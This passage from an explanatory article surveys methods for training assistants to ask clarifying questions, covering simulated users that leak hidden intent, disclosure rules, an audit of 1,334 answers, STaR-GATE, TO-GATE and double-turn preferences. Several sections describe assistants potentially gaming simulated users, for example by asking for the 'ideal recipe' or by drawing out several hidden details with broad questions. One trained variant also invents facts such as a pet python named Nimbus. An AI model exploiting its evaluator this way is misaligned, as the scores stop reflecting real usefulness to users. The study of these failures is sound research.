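|---|---|---|---|
| Only when asked about it | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| In reply to any question | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
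| In its opening message | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A different kind of leak can occur when the simulated user holds a finished answer, as Zhang, Knox and Choi's does. For example, it might have a reference recipe for penne with aubergine, and the assistant might ask, "What would the ideal recipe say?" If the simulated user recites the recipe, the assistant can copy it for full marks. A real person couldn't answer this question, because they came to the assistant to get a recipe, so training would give the highest reward to a question that is useless in practice.

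Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search*, measured how much leaking the intent can help a search engine that asks a question before showing results. One of their simulated users repeated its whole intent whatever the question was. The quality of the top result, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.133 with no reply, 0.198 with replies written by people, and 0.216 with this simulated user. Yet crowd workers found its replies the least natural of the three simulated users they rated. Selecting a simulated user by search performance alone would therefore have meant choosing the one that leaks the most.

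Less extreme simulators also leak the user's intent. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user who wants to register for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, types only "SAT", and the search engine asks whether they need information about San Antonio International Airport. The person who answered this wrote "No." Although the question had nothing to do with the exam, a simulator that the researchers had fine-tuned on such answers revealed the full intent, replying that no, it needed to register to take the SAT exam.

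GPT-4 had a related fault in that it answered bad questions too well. When a search engine asked which medium the user preferred for a newspaper, the human replied "I don't understand," while GPT-4 replied that either a physical or a digital format would do. Wang and colleagues warn that a search engine trained on such replies could learn that the quality of its questions doesn't matter.

### What the disclosure rules say

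Pranav M R and colleagues require their simulated user to answer truthfully, in one or two casual sentences, and to reveal only what the assistant asked about. If a question covers several specific things, the simulated user answers only the most relevant one. Otherwise an assistant could get four details from one question by asking about diet, budget, allergies and cooking time together. If a question isn't about anything in particular, such as "What else should I know?", the simulated user gives a fixed reply, "Ask me about one specific thing." If the assistant asks about something the user's description doesn't cover, the simulated user says it has no preference.

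The rule against open-ended questions can block useful ones. With ten equally likely pasta dishes, "What kind of pasta do you like?" is a better question than "Do you want carbonara?", and most people would happily answer it. A broader question that doesn't name a topic, like "Is there anything I should know before I start?", is just as normal between a cook and a guest, but an assistant can't learn its value from a simulated user that refuses to answer it.

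The rule about silence prevents a language model from making things up. Suppose the simulated vegetarian claims to hate mushrooms, which its intent doesn't mention. The scorer has no record of this preference, so the assistant gets no credit for leaving mushrooms out. Without a rule, the simulator can also leak its intent when asked about something the intent doesn't cover. In another case from Wang and colleagues, the user wants cheat codes for PlayStation 2 games, and the search engine asks what types of games they like. The person answering wrote "Role playing", which appears nowhere in the intent. The fine-tuned simulator instead repeated that it wanted cheat codes for PlayStation 2 games.

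But a description can leave out something the user cares about. If the simulated user then answers "no preference", it tells the assistant that any choice will do, when in fact the preference was never written down. Montazeralghaem and colleagues have their simulated user say "I don't know" instead, but they also take this to mean that the user has no specific preference.

Other designs penalize the assistant for asking an unhelpful question. When Zhang and colleagues test an assistant, their simulated user may decline to answer a question if no reply would indicate the final answer the user expects. They then count the assistant's final answer for that user as wrong. Under this rule, asking about the pot would earn nothing, because the assistant would lose its even chance of guessing the diet. Luo and colleagues have the simulated user object that the question is unimportant, and they reduce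 the assistant's reward during the second stage of training.

A simulated user can also stop answering. In one version of the image task, the program secretly draws the number of questions $p$ that the user will tolerate, up to a budget $B$:

$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}, \qquad b = 1, \ldots, B.$$

With a budget of ten questions, about 35% of these users give up after five or fewer, and on average they answer six or seven. The exponent of 1.5 is a guess about how users lose patience. It makes later stopping points more likely, whereas an exponent of 1 would make them all equally likely.

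### Enforcing the rules

All of these rules are instructions in a prompt, and language models don't always follow instructions. Several research groups have therefore added checks.

Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4 as the simulated user during testing and tell it not to include the expected answer in its reply. A program removes any reply that does include it and treats the case as though the user had declined to answer. This check takes little compute and doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it catches only the exact words. If the expected answer is "Olympia", a reply of "the place with the great statue of Zeus" would pass.

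They also use different simulators for training and testing. During training, a model they fine-tuned for the purpose writes the user's replies. This saves money and prevents an assistant from scoring well in the test merely by exploiting the quirks of the simulator it trained with. However, the two simulators are not fully independent, because the fine-tuned one was trained on replies that GPT-4 had written. If GPT-4 tends to reveal too much, the fine-tuned simulator may well do the same.

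*IntentRL* screens the assistant's questions before a language model answers them. An embedding model converts each question, the conversation so far and the hidden intents into lists of numbers, so that a program can measure the question's similarity to the other two. The program flags a question as a repetition if its similarity to the conversation is above 0.92, and as irrelevant if its similarity to the intents is below 0.8. Only a question that passes both tests goes to Gemini 3 Pro, which picks the matching intent and writes a natural reply, so an unrelated question can't lead the model to reveal an intent.

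The screening has two weaknesses. Similar wording is only a rough sign of a useful question, so a good question worded unexpectedly could fail. Once a question has passed, the prompt tells Gemini to include every detail of the matching intent. For the social strata, one question about the middle class could get an answer that gives both its size and its financial capacity, since both belong to the same intent.

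Montazeralghaem and colleagues fine-tuned the simulator on examples that link each question to the entries in the user's profile that answer it. This trains the simulator to find the relevant entries and ignore the rest. They found that the fine-tuned simulator gave significantly better results than the original model.

*ToolTurns* mainly tries to keep the simulated user from inventing facts. The simulated user must not attribute to the assistant or its tools any name, number or date that hasn't appeared in the conversation. Without this rule, it might ask about a 7 p.m. start that the assistant never mentioned, and the assistant would have to correct it or play along. The simulated user may still add preferences of its own, so its intent can grow during the conversation. That suits a test with follow-up requests, but it would be awkward in a system that scores the assistant against a fixed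 list.

Gholami and colleagues also have a language model check each of the simulated user's messages for eleven kinds of fault, such as repetition, and rewrite the faulty ones. In a trial with 1,272 messages, it rewrote 536. A separate set of simple automatic rules found 335 faults in these messages before the rewriting and 197 afterwards. People who compared the two versions without knowing which was which preferred the new one in 76 of 120 pairs. One possible reason so many faults remained is that the same model writes, checks and corrects the messages, so it may overlook its own mistakes.

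### An audit of 1,334 answers

Training gives an assistant many chances to discover a simulated user's weaknesses. Pranav M R and colleagues trained two assistants, each over more than 70,000 practice conversations, one with a patient user that answered every question and the other with an impatient user that could stop early. In October 2026 they published an audit of how well the simulated user had followed its rules with each assistant.

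The audit covers conversations about 78 new images. The simulated user was patient, and the assistant asked exactly one question for each hidden detail, which produced 667 answers per assistant. A language model judge read each answer alongside the full description and recorded which hidden details the answer revealed. It also recorded whether the question had asked for each detail specifically, by topic, or not at all. In the pasta example, "Are you vegetarian?" would count as specific and "What is your diet?" as by topic.

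| | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden details in an answer | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Answers that gave away at least two of them | 31% | 20% |
| Answers that deflected the question | 5% | 15% |
| Answers that stated no preference | 15% | 17% |
| Revealed details: asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Revealed details: asked for by topic | 81% | 83% |
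| Revealed details: volunteered | 1% | 3% |

The last row is the most reassuring because almost every detail the simulated user revealed was related to the question. These assistants therefore did not succeed by asking about pots and waiting for the user to mention the diet unprompted. The deflections show that the rule against open-ended questions also had some effect.

The simulated user followed the rule of one detail at a time much less reliably. Of its answers to the first assistant, 31% contained at least two hidden details. Those answers account for at least 0.62 of the 1.06 details per answer, so more than half of the details it revealed came in answers with several. The same is true for the second assistant, with at least 0.40 out of 0.74. Some of these answers are harmless. "A black horse and buggy facing right" is a natural answer to a question about the picture on the sign, but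 it counts as two details because the list has a separate entry for the direction.

Pranav M R and colleagues ran the audit partly to find out whether the assistants were exploiting the simulated user with broad questions that draw out several details at once. They conclude that the assistants largely recover details by asking for them. That is fair, but it doesn't rule out broad questions, because a question can name a topic and still be very broad. When the first assistant later worked with real people, its typical questions included "What should be included in the foreground", which is just specific enough to avoid the deflection rule but leaves the user to decide what matters. Such a question may be perfectly good for a person to answer, but part of the assistant's score could come from learning how much the simulated user will reveal at once, rather than which detail is worth asking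 about.

Auditing the untrained assistant would have helped to settle this by showing whether answers with several details became more common with training, but the audit covered only the two trained assistants. The judge was also the same model as the simulated user, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If that model interprets questions too broadly, it would reveal too much as the user and then accept those answers as the judge.

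The audit also didn't measure whether the answers were true. The judge looked only for details on the hidden list, so a false detail would not have shown up in the results. If the simulated user had said the sky behind the caution sign was grey, the audit would have recorded only that the answer didn't reveal that the sky was blue.

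## Can a model learn to ask from selected conversations?

An assistant can use conversations with a simulated user to imitate its own best questions instead of somebody else's answers. It holds many conversations, a scoring rule selects those that went well, and training makes the questions in them more likely. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls this pattern generate-then-filter. The assistant asked these questions without seeing the hidden intent, so imitating them doesn't require information it lacks.

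Andukuri and colleagues applied this idea to clarifying questions in STaR-GATE. STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method in which a model attempts problems with known answers and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. In STaR-GATE, the model trains on conversations instead.

### Zara's job interview

STaR-GATE uses three models. The questioner, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is the assistant being trained. The roleplayer, the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, simulates the user. The oracle, GPT-4, reads a description of the user and writes a gold response to the user's request.

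One of these users is Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. She grew up in a small town on the Croatian coast, sails to relax, and exchanges letters with a stranger who sent her a message in a bottle. She asks how to prepare for a job interview. The gold response includes advice to review her latest research, make sure her internet connection is stable because she lives somewhere remote, and find a routine that calms her as sailing does. The questioner sees only her name and her request.

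The requests come from a public collection of questions to assistants, such as what wine goes with steak or how to contact a member of Congress. GPT-4 wrote 110 personas like Zara's. Each of the two training sets pairs 250 requests with each of 50 personas, and the test set pairs 50 new requests with each of 10 new personas. That makes 25,500 pairs (12,500 + 12,500 + 500), each with its own gold response.

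### Choosing the best of ten

A good conversation should make the gold response easier to predict. To score a conversation, Andukuri and colleagues therefore show it to the original assistant, as it was before any training, and compute the log-probability that this model gives to the gold response. Write $x$ for the request, $z$ for the persona, $g_{x,z}$ for the gold response, $s$ for the conversation and $p_0$ for the original assistant. Training looks for questions that maximise

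$$J = \sum_{x,z} \mathbb{E}_s\,[\log p_0(g_{x,z} \mid x, s)].$$

In the pasta example, suppose there are only two gold responses, one for each diet. Before the conversation, the original assistant gives each a probability of ½, which is a score of −1 in bits. Once the user has said whether they are vegetarian, the right recipe has a probability of 1 and the score is 0. After a question about the large pot, the score is still −1. The improvement is exactly the information gain of each question. More generally, if the original assistant's probabilities are accurate, the average improvement is the information that the conversation provides about the gold response:

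$$\mathbb{E}\,[\log p_0(g \mid x, s) - \log p_0(g \mid x)] = I(g; s \mid x).$$

The score doesn't need a list of preferences or a judge, but it covers every word of the gold response, relevant or not. A question about Zara's hobbies raises the score because the gold response mentions sailing, which has little to do with job interviews. GPT-4 was instructed to leave out irrelevant background but evidently didn't always do so. The score also includes no penalty for asking questions.

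Each round of training has four steps:

1. For every request and persona, the current assistant holds ten conversations with the simulated user, each with one to three questions.
2. The original assistant scores them, and a program keeps the best.
3. The current assistant writes a final response based on the best conversation.
4. Training starts again from the original assistant and teaches it to reproduce the selected questions and the final response.

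Andukuri and colleagues ran three rounds, alternating between the two training sets so that the assistant didn't generate conversations about requests and personas it had just trained on.

With $q_k$ for the questions, $h_k$ for the user's answers and $r$ for the final response, the loss for a selected conversation $s^*$ is

$$-\sum_k \log \pi(q_k \mid x, q_1, h_1, \ldots, q_{k-1}, h_{k-1}) - \log \pi(r \mid x, s^*).$$

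The user's answers appear only to the right of the bar, so the assistant reads them but doesn't learn to write them. Programmers call this masking them from the loss. The answers are masked because they depend on the persona. An assistant that learned to predict Zara's answers would learn to guess that a stranger is an astrophysicist, and training is supposed to replace that kind of guess with a question.

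### The trouble with lucky questions

The assistant can't see the persona, but the selection step depends on it through the gold response. Keeping only the best conversation therefore rewards luck. Take the ten equally likely pasta dishes again, and suppose the assistant has one yes-or-no question. Half the time it guesses a dish at random, such as carbonara. The other half, it asks a question that splits the dishes into two groups of five, such as whether the user wants a tomato sauce. Splitting is better on average, because it always leaves five dishes, while a guess leaves nine dishes nine times out of ten. But a correct guess leaves only one dish, so it beats any split when only the best conversation is kept.

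The chance of at least one lucky guess in ten conversations with the same user is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. About 40% of the selected questions are then guesses, compared with 50% before, so training slowly improves the assistant. With twenty conversations, the chance of a lucky guess would be 64%, and training would make the assistant guess more often. In STaR-GATE, the assistant is prompted to ask open-ended questions, which makes lucky guesses less likely, but an open-ended question can still, by chance, be about the one hobby that the gold response mentions.

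Weighting every conversation by its score would avoid the problem, because a question's unlucky outcomes would count as well as its lucky ones. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, proposed such a method for a different reason, which is that keeping only the top conversations throws away information about the rest. They maximise

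$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for the whole conversation. STaR-GATE in effect replaces $r$ with 1 for selected conversations and 0 for all others.

A version of the weighted method that also adjusts for problem difficulty had the best accuracy in seven of twelve comparisons on six datasets. Variants of STaR-GATE were the strongest of the older methods. However, the user in these experiments followed a fixed script, asking the assistant to solve a problem, then to think harder, then to give a final answer. Because this user had no hidden intent, the comparison is about how to learn from scored conversations and provides little evidence about learning to ask.

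### What the assistant got better at

On the new requests and personas, STaR-GATE's gold responses became more likely with training. Some of this increase did not depend on the user's own answers. When Andukuri and colleagues had a different persona answer the assistant's questions as a control, the original user's gold response still became more likely from round to round, though it stayed much less likely than with the original user's answers. They attribute this increase to overlap between personas. For example, June owns a bistro and loves music, while Reece cooks Creole food and listens to vintage jazz, so some of June's answers are also true of Reece. The gap between the two likelihoods shows how much depends on hearing from the right user.

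In the main test, the trained assistant and the original one each questioned the simulated user and wrote a final response, and GPT-4 chose the response that better suited the persona. After two rounds of training, the trained assistant won 72% of about 300 comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. The original assistant also had to ask questions, so this figure doesn't measure the benefit of asking over not asking.

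In Zara's case, the original assistant asked about the industry, the role and the company's culture. It then gave ten pieces of mostly generic advice, including to dress professionally. The trained assistant also asked about her strengths and weaknesses, and she said she sometimes struggled to express herself in non-technical language. Its first piece of advice was to practise explaining complex ideas in simple terms. It asked about at least four topics in one message, although it had been prompted to ask a bite-sized question. One transcript is weak evidence, but the score favours crowded questions because the number of turns is limited and long questions aren't penalised.

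Asking better questions accounted for some of the jump to a 72% win rate, but most of it required training the assistant to use the answers it got. When the original assistant wrote the final responses from the trained assistant's conversations, its win rate was 57% after two rounds and 50% after three. Those conversations did contain useful information, because the original assistant assigned the gold responses a higher probability when given the conversations, but it made little use of that information in its own responses.

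The training also taught the assistant what to ask but not whether to ask. The prompt told the assistant to ask an open-ended question on every turn and threatened a $2,000 charge if it gave a final answer instead. A program picked the number of questions at random, and a separate prompt then requested the final response.

The gains partly carried over to simulated users that the assistant hadn't trained with. The win rate was 65% after two rounds when Mistral-7B-Instruct played the user, and peaked at 62% after one round with Gemma-7B-Instruct. These smaller models may be worse at playing a user, or the assistant may have adapted to the simulated user it trained with. Andukuri and colleagues recommend training with several simulated users, but they didn't try it.

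### The python called Nimbus

Two other versions of STaR-GATE test the argument about imitation. They differ from the main version only in what the assistant learned to write after the selected questions.

In one version, the model imitated the oracle's gold responses instead of its own. Its win rate fell at first and then settled near 50%, so it was no better than the original assistant. Its question led Zara to mention her research, her sailing and the town in Croatia, and its response used some of these facts. But it also told her to write a good resume "since you're a writer" and to practise her answers with "your pet python, Nimbus". Zara had not mentioned writing or a snake, and neither is in her persona.

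The imitation gap explains how this can happen. The oracle's responses refer to facts that never came up in the conversation. The assistant can't know these facts, but it can learn that good responses contain personal details. The imitator that best fits the training data therefore supplies details typical of the users in that data. The assistant still asks questions, because it learned those separately, so here the gap affects the response. Andukuri and colleagues attribute the poor win rate to inventions like Nimbus, though they didn't report how common such inventions were. This version's conversations scored slightly higher than the main version's on the likelihood of the gold response, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a better response.

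In the other version, the assistant learned only the questions. Its win rate fell over the rounds because it forgot how to answer. When prompted for a final response to Zara, it instead asked her how she planned to work her sailing hobby into the interview.

The main version avoids both failures by training on a response that the assistant wrote itself. Whoever writes this response has nothing to go on except the conversation, so the assistant can learn to reproduce it without inventing facts. It also keeps the new assistant's way of answering close to the previous one's. Formally, it limits the divergence

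$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(r \mid x, s)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(r \mid x, s)\big),$$

which measures how much the two versions differ in their responses to the same conversation.

### Replacing GPT-4

GPT-4 wrote the personas and the gold responses, and it also judged the results. If GPT-4 favours responses that mention the user's background, the gold responses will mention it, the selection will favour questions about it, and the judge will reward the outcome. This is more likely because the judge was told to choose the response more aligned with the user's background and preferences, not the more useful one. No people took part in the conversations or the judging. Pranav M R and colleagues, who build on this line of work, later tested their image assistant with 76 people.

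The oracle doesn't have to be GPT-4. In an exploratory run, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the questioner, the roleplayer and the oracle, and its win rate after one round was 65%, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the oracle. This makes sense if the gold response is only used to measure the conversation. It has to differ between users in the right way, but it doesn't have to be better than anything the assistant could write, because the assistant never copies it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model's biases may grow when it both generates and judges the training data, and a single round is too short to rule that out.

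GPT-4's judgments also depend on which response comes first. In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2026) trained their own copy of STaR-GATE and had GPT-4 judge its responses in both orders. The win rate was 82% when the trained assistant's response came first and 66% when it came second. Andukuri and colleagues had randomised the order, which averages out this effect, and the mean of Dou and Liu's two figures, 74%, is close to the original 72%.

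### Learning from the worst conversation too

STaR-GATE ignores the nine conversations it doesn't select. TO-GATE also uses the worst of the ten. It first imitates the best conversations, much as STaR-GATE does, and then applies preference training, in the form of DPO, to pairs of best and worst. For the questions $q_w$ from the best conversation and $q_l$ from the worst, the loss is

$$L_c = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(q_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(q_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_l \mid x)}\right).$$

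Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the assistant before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls when the good questions become more likely relative to the bad ones. A second loss $L_o$ does the same for the final responses, and the total is

$$L = \frac{1}{1+\lambda} L_c + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} L_o.$$

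Dou and Liu set $\lambda$ to 2, so the responses count twice as much as the questions.

In the example with ten dishes, the contrast offsets the effect of luck. The worst of the ten conversations is almost always an unlucky guess. In about 40% of the pairs, a lucky guess beats an unlucky one, but these pairs cancel out across users, because a guess of carbonara is lucky for one user and unlucky for the others. In the remaining 60%, a splitting question beats a guess, so training moves the assistant towards asking splitting questions.

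The table gives win rates against the original assistant when Mistral-7B asked the questions.

| Training method | Trained assistant's response first | Trained assistant's response second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 74% | 49% | 61% |
| STaR-GATE | 82% | 66% | 74% |
| TO-GATE | 90% | 76% | 83% |

DPO alone did worse than STaR-GATE. Dou and Liu blame noise in the automatically generated conversations and conclude that the assistant should learn by imitation first. With Gemma-7B as the questioner, TO-GATE's lead over STaR-GATE shrank to 3.7 points (81.5% against 77.8%). The Mistral version's win rate fell to 77.5% without the contrast between questions, but only to 81% without the separate treatment of final responses.

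The conversations made the gold responses increasingly likely until the third round, but after the second round the quality of the final responses no longer rose in step with that likelihood. The likelihood of a gold response is evidently an imperfect measure of the quality of the assistant's own response. A program can check the assistant's response when a request has a short correct answer, but advice for Zara has no such answer.

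### Emptying a profile one fact at a time

Without holding any conversations, Montazeralghaem and colleagues create questions for the assistant to imitate. They start with a complete profile of someone's taste in films. Gemini 2.0, a large language model from Google, sorts the profile's entries from general to specific and writes questions that would reveal them. A program then removes the entries step by step, starting with the most specific.

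In their example, the first entry removed is a limited interest in animated musicals, along with the question "Do you have any interest in animated musical dramas?" The next is the list of favourite directors, and then the taste in humour. The last of the eight questions asks about genres, and removing that entry leaves the profile empty. Each removal produces one training example, which pairs the remaining profile with the question that would restore the missing entry. If $P_t$ is the partial profile and $Q_t$ is the question, training minimises $-\log \pi(Q_t \mid P_t)$. The idea comes from diffusion models, which learn to produce images by restoring ones that have been gradually covered in noise.

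The examples form a conversation when read in reverse order. The assistant starts with an empty profile, asks about genres, adds the answer to the profile, and then asks a more specific question.

Although this training is plain imitation, it made the assistant better at working out a user's profile. In the test, a trained assistant and an untrained one each started with an empty profile and could ask a simulated user up to ten questions. The researchers then compared the resulting profile with the real one. Training raised the match from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU. Both measure overlapping wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained assistant also learned the intended order of questions, usually asking about genres and decades first, directors later, and special effects and atmosphere last.

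It worked because each example shows the assistant only what it would know at that point in a real conversation. When the profile is empty, the right question for almost every user is about genres, so the choice of question hardly depends on hidden information and there is almost no imitation gap.

The separation isn't perfect, because Gemini saw the complete profile when it wrote the questions. It would have had little reason to ask about animated musicals if the profile hadn't mentioned them. An assistant that sees only the partial profile can't tell which users have such an entry, so it will also ask some who don't. Ordering the questions from general to specific limits this problem, because the early questions suit everyone and only the late ones depend on hidden entries.

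The fine-tuned simulated user had learned from the same questions, so it may have been especially good at answering the trained assistant. That can't fully explain the improvement, because the assistant also did better with a version of Gemini that had no such fine-tuning. The evaluation covered only films, and it measured how well the assistant rebuilt a profile, not whether anyone got a better recommendation.

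Requests to software tools suit this approach particularly well. A tool for ordering food or booking a ride has a fixed list of inputs, so an assistant can check which ones the user hasn't supplied. *AskToAct* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) removed such inputs from complete requests, for example the words "fried chicken" and "Lyft", and used GPT-4 to help write dialogues in which an assistant asks for them. A small model trained to imitate these dialogues recovered more than 79% of the missing inputs, and it also worked with tools that weren't in its training data. Some dialogues contained a bad question followed by a correction. *AskToAct* masked the bad questions from the loss so that the model learned to recover from such mistakes but not to make them.

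Even carefully built examples may not teach an assistant which questions are worth asking. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, deleted details from software bug reports and turned the gaps into questions. They then discarded any question that named something found only in the full report, which removes the most obvious leaks of the deleted details. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate 3,000 examples asked an average of 1.5 questions per report. A coding program that received the answers fixed 24.2% of 250 bugs, four or five more bugs than without any questions (22.4%). With the full report, it fixed 41.6%. The model often asked about details already in the report or asked questions that would fit any bug. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded relevant questions that the user could answer, raised the share of fixed bugs to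 36.8%.

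## How can a question be rewarded for what happens later?

Models guess partly because they copy well-informed writers and partly because of preference training, in which a person or a reward model (a model trained to predict people's ratings) usually scores one reply at a time. A clarifying question helps only when the assistant uses the answer a turn or two later, after the question has been scored.

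In the pasta example, suppose the raters send the request themselves, so they can tell whether a recipe suits their diet. They see two possible replies, a recipe and the question "Are you vegetarian?" The recipe suits half of them and scores 0.5 on average. The question scores 0 because it contains no recipe, even though an assistant that asks it goes on to score 0.9. Raters who judge somebody else's request favor the recipe even more, because they can't tell that a well-written carbonara recipe is wrong for this user and may give it full marks. Either way, training on these ratings makes the question rarer. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this is why chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions.

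### What preference training does to questions

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that language models ask fewer questions than people do in the same conversations. The study took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and persuasion. At each of the expert's turns, a language model read the real conversation so far and wrote its own version of the next message. In the emotional support conversations, 28% of the human supporters' messages were follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the supporter has understood, compared with 11% of GPT-3.5's. The human supporters asked for clarification in 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

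To look for the cause, they trained Mistral 7B, first by imitation and then with DPO, and tested it at ten points in each stage. Imitation did not measurably change how often the model asked questions at the same moments as the human supporter. This agreement fell during DPO, and the finished model wrote follow-up questions in 16% of its messages, down from 20%. Clarifying questions stayed below 1% throughout, so the experiment is mainly evidence about follow-up questions.

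In UltraFeedback, the preference data used for this training, rejected replies also contained questions more often than preferred ones (18.4% versus 13.8%). The count includes any question, even a polite offer of more help. A language model supplied the ratings, so a preference for answers can enter the training data without any human rater.

A prompt that told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its follow-up rate to 42%, 1.5 times the human rate, but the model's timing matched the humans' only slightly better than before. Rewarding a model for every question, whether or not the answer helped, would probably have the same fault.

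### How often do current models ask?

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined real conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The AI assistants clarified something in 2% of their messages, a third of the rate for users, and gave more than the user had asked for in 45%. People who played the assistant in a collection of booking conversations also clarified in only 2% of their messages, so the low rate alone doesn't show a failing. But users corrected these human assistants or rephrased a request in about 7% of messages, compared with 23% for users of the AI assistants. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

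Shaikh and colleagues also assembled 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. A trained model had predicted that most of them would lead to further questions or corrections from the user. One message reads, in full, "I need to remove a heart". The seven models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a suitable question in 2.2% of the cases that seemed to call for one.

These models do notice ambiguity when asked about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on a sample from AmbigQA, a collection of search questions that annotators have marked as ambiguous or clear. Most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, often 60% to 80%. These rates overstate how well many of the models can judge ambiguity, because they also called clear questions ambiguous. When the task was to answer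 the questions, even the models most inclined to clarify did so only about 5% of the time, and adding relevant Wikipedia passages lowered the rate further. Su and Cardie blame rewards that favour answering, but their experiment doesn't test this.

de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *InfoQuest*, measured how much an assistant finds out. A simulated user opens with a vague request, such as wanting to "connect with more people who understand what I'm going through", and reveals at most one new fact per message. A judge checks the assistant's progress against five points, and the conversation ends after ten turns at the latest. The best of twelve models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, covered 4.4 points in 8 turns on average, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, covered 3.6 in 9.2.

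These scores overstate how well the models ask. The simulated user starts giving hints after two unproductive turns, and some of the five points concern the advice itself, such as whether the assistant identified places on campus to meet people. A long list of suggestions can cover several of these points without any questions. Such lists were the most common failure de Oliveira and colleagues observed. A model can also have a high success rate even if it questions users inefficiently. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes extra turns, Llama 4 Scout had a high success rate but lost reward because its conversations were long.

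Newer models that act on a computer ask more often, but the rate varies widely. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents instructions for maintaining software systems, many of them vague about which file, branch or server the user meant. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in up to 44.5%. The harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer, also made a large difference. A small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but in 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues think this may depend on whether the harness has a built-in way for the model to ask the user a question. How often an assistant asks therefore depends on more than its training, though they too argue that rewarding completed tasks favours acting over asking.

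*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-v4 and GLM-5.3 families in four harnesses. It made each of 48 tasks vague or incomplete in six ways. On average, the models asked clarifying questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of these runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth.

Their experiment also shows how much a score can change when it accounts for what follows a question. Nobody answered the agents, so an agent that stopped to ask usually left its task unfinished. When the instructions didn't state the goal, only 12.5% of runs succeeded. The researchers then replaced each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete instructions, as if the user had supplied everything that was missing, and the estimated success rate rose to 36.6%. This estimate is optimistic because a real answer might not fill every gap. When the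 instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, the same calculation raised the success rate only from 0% to 3.2%. Agents rarely asked questions in those runs, and an agent that doesn't know about a restriction has little reason to ask.

### Which World Cup?

Zhang and colleagues propose letting the conversation run for another turn before anyone rates it. They call the resulting ratings double-turn preferences. Several simulated users send the same request, but each expects a different answer. The assistant drafts several possible first replies. If a reply is a clarifying question, every simulated user responds to it, and the assistant then gives each of them a final answer. The score of the reply is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. With $k$ users, where user $i$ wants $y_i$ and receives $\hat{y}_i$, it is

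$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

If the first reply is already an answer, every user receives that same answer.

Suppose three people ask, "Who won the 2019 World Cup?" One means women's football, which the United States won, another means men's cricket, which England won, and the third means men's rugby, which South Africa won. Suppose also that the assistant says "England" whenever it can't tell which tournament the user means.

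| First reply | Football fan | Cricket fan | Rugby fan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "England." | wrong | right | wrong | 1/3 |
| "Do you want the winner or the score?" | wrong | right | wrong | 1/3 |
| "Do you mean rugby?" | wrong | right | right | 2/3 |
| "Which sport do you mean?" | right | right | right | 1 |

The second reply is a question, but all three users respond that they want the winner, so the assistant learns nothing and says "England" to each of them. The question therefore ties with the direct answer. Zhang and colleagues break such ties in favour of answering directly, so "England." would be the preferred reply in training. "Do you mean rugby?" helps the rugby fan but leaves the other two with a guess, while "Which sport do you mean?" helps all three.

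Scoring a question with several users also avoids rewarding it for luck. STaR-GATE compares conversations with a single user, so "Do you mean rugby?" looks perfect whenever that user happens to be the rugby fan. Averaged over all three users, it scores lower than the question about the sport. Averaging also counts the users in the minority. If nine out of ten users meant cricket, a majority vote would favor "England.", but the question about the sport would still score higher on average, at 1 against 0.9.

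A question's score depends on how well the assistant can use the reply. If the assistant wrongly believed that New Zealand won the rugby tournament, "Which sport do you mean?" would score only 2/3. The same question's score can therefore change as the assistant learns.

The tie rule gives almost no weight to the user's time. If one user in twenty meant rugby and the rest meant cricket, asking would raise the score from 0.95 to 1, so the rule would favor asking even though nineteen people would have to answer a needless question. With the 0.1 penalty from the pasta example, answering directly would score higher.

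### Four ways to choose a question

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, using three base models that had had no chat training: Llama 2 and Gemma, with 7 billion parameters each, and Llama 3, with 8 billion. First, each model imitated clarifying questions that GPT-4 had written with a set of possible answers in view. The trained model then drafted six questions per request, and the researchers ranked them in three different ways:

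- An off-the-shelf reward model, Starling, rated each question as a single reply. It had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies.
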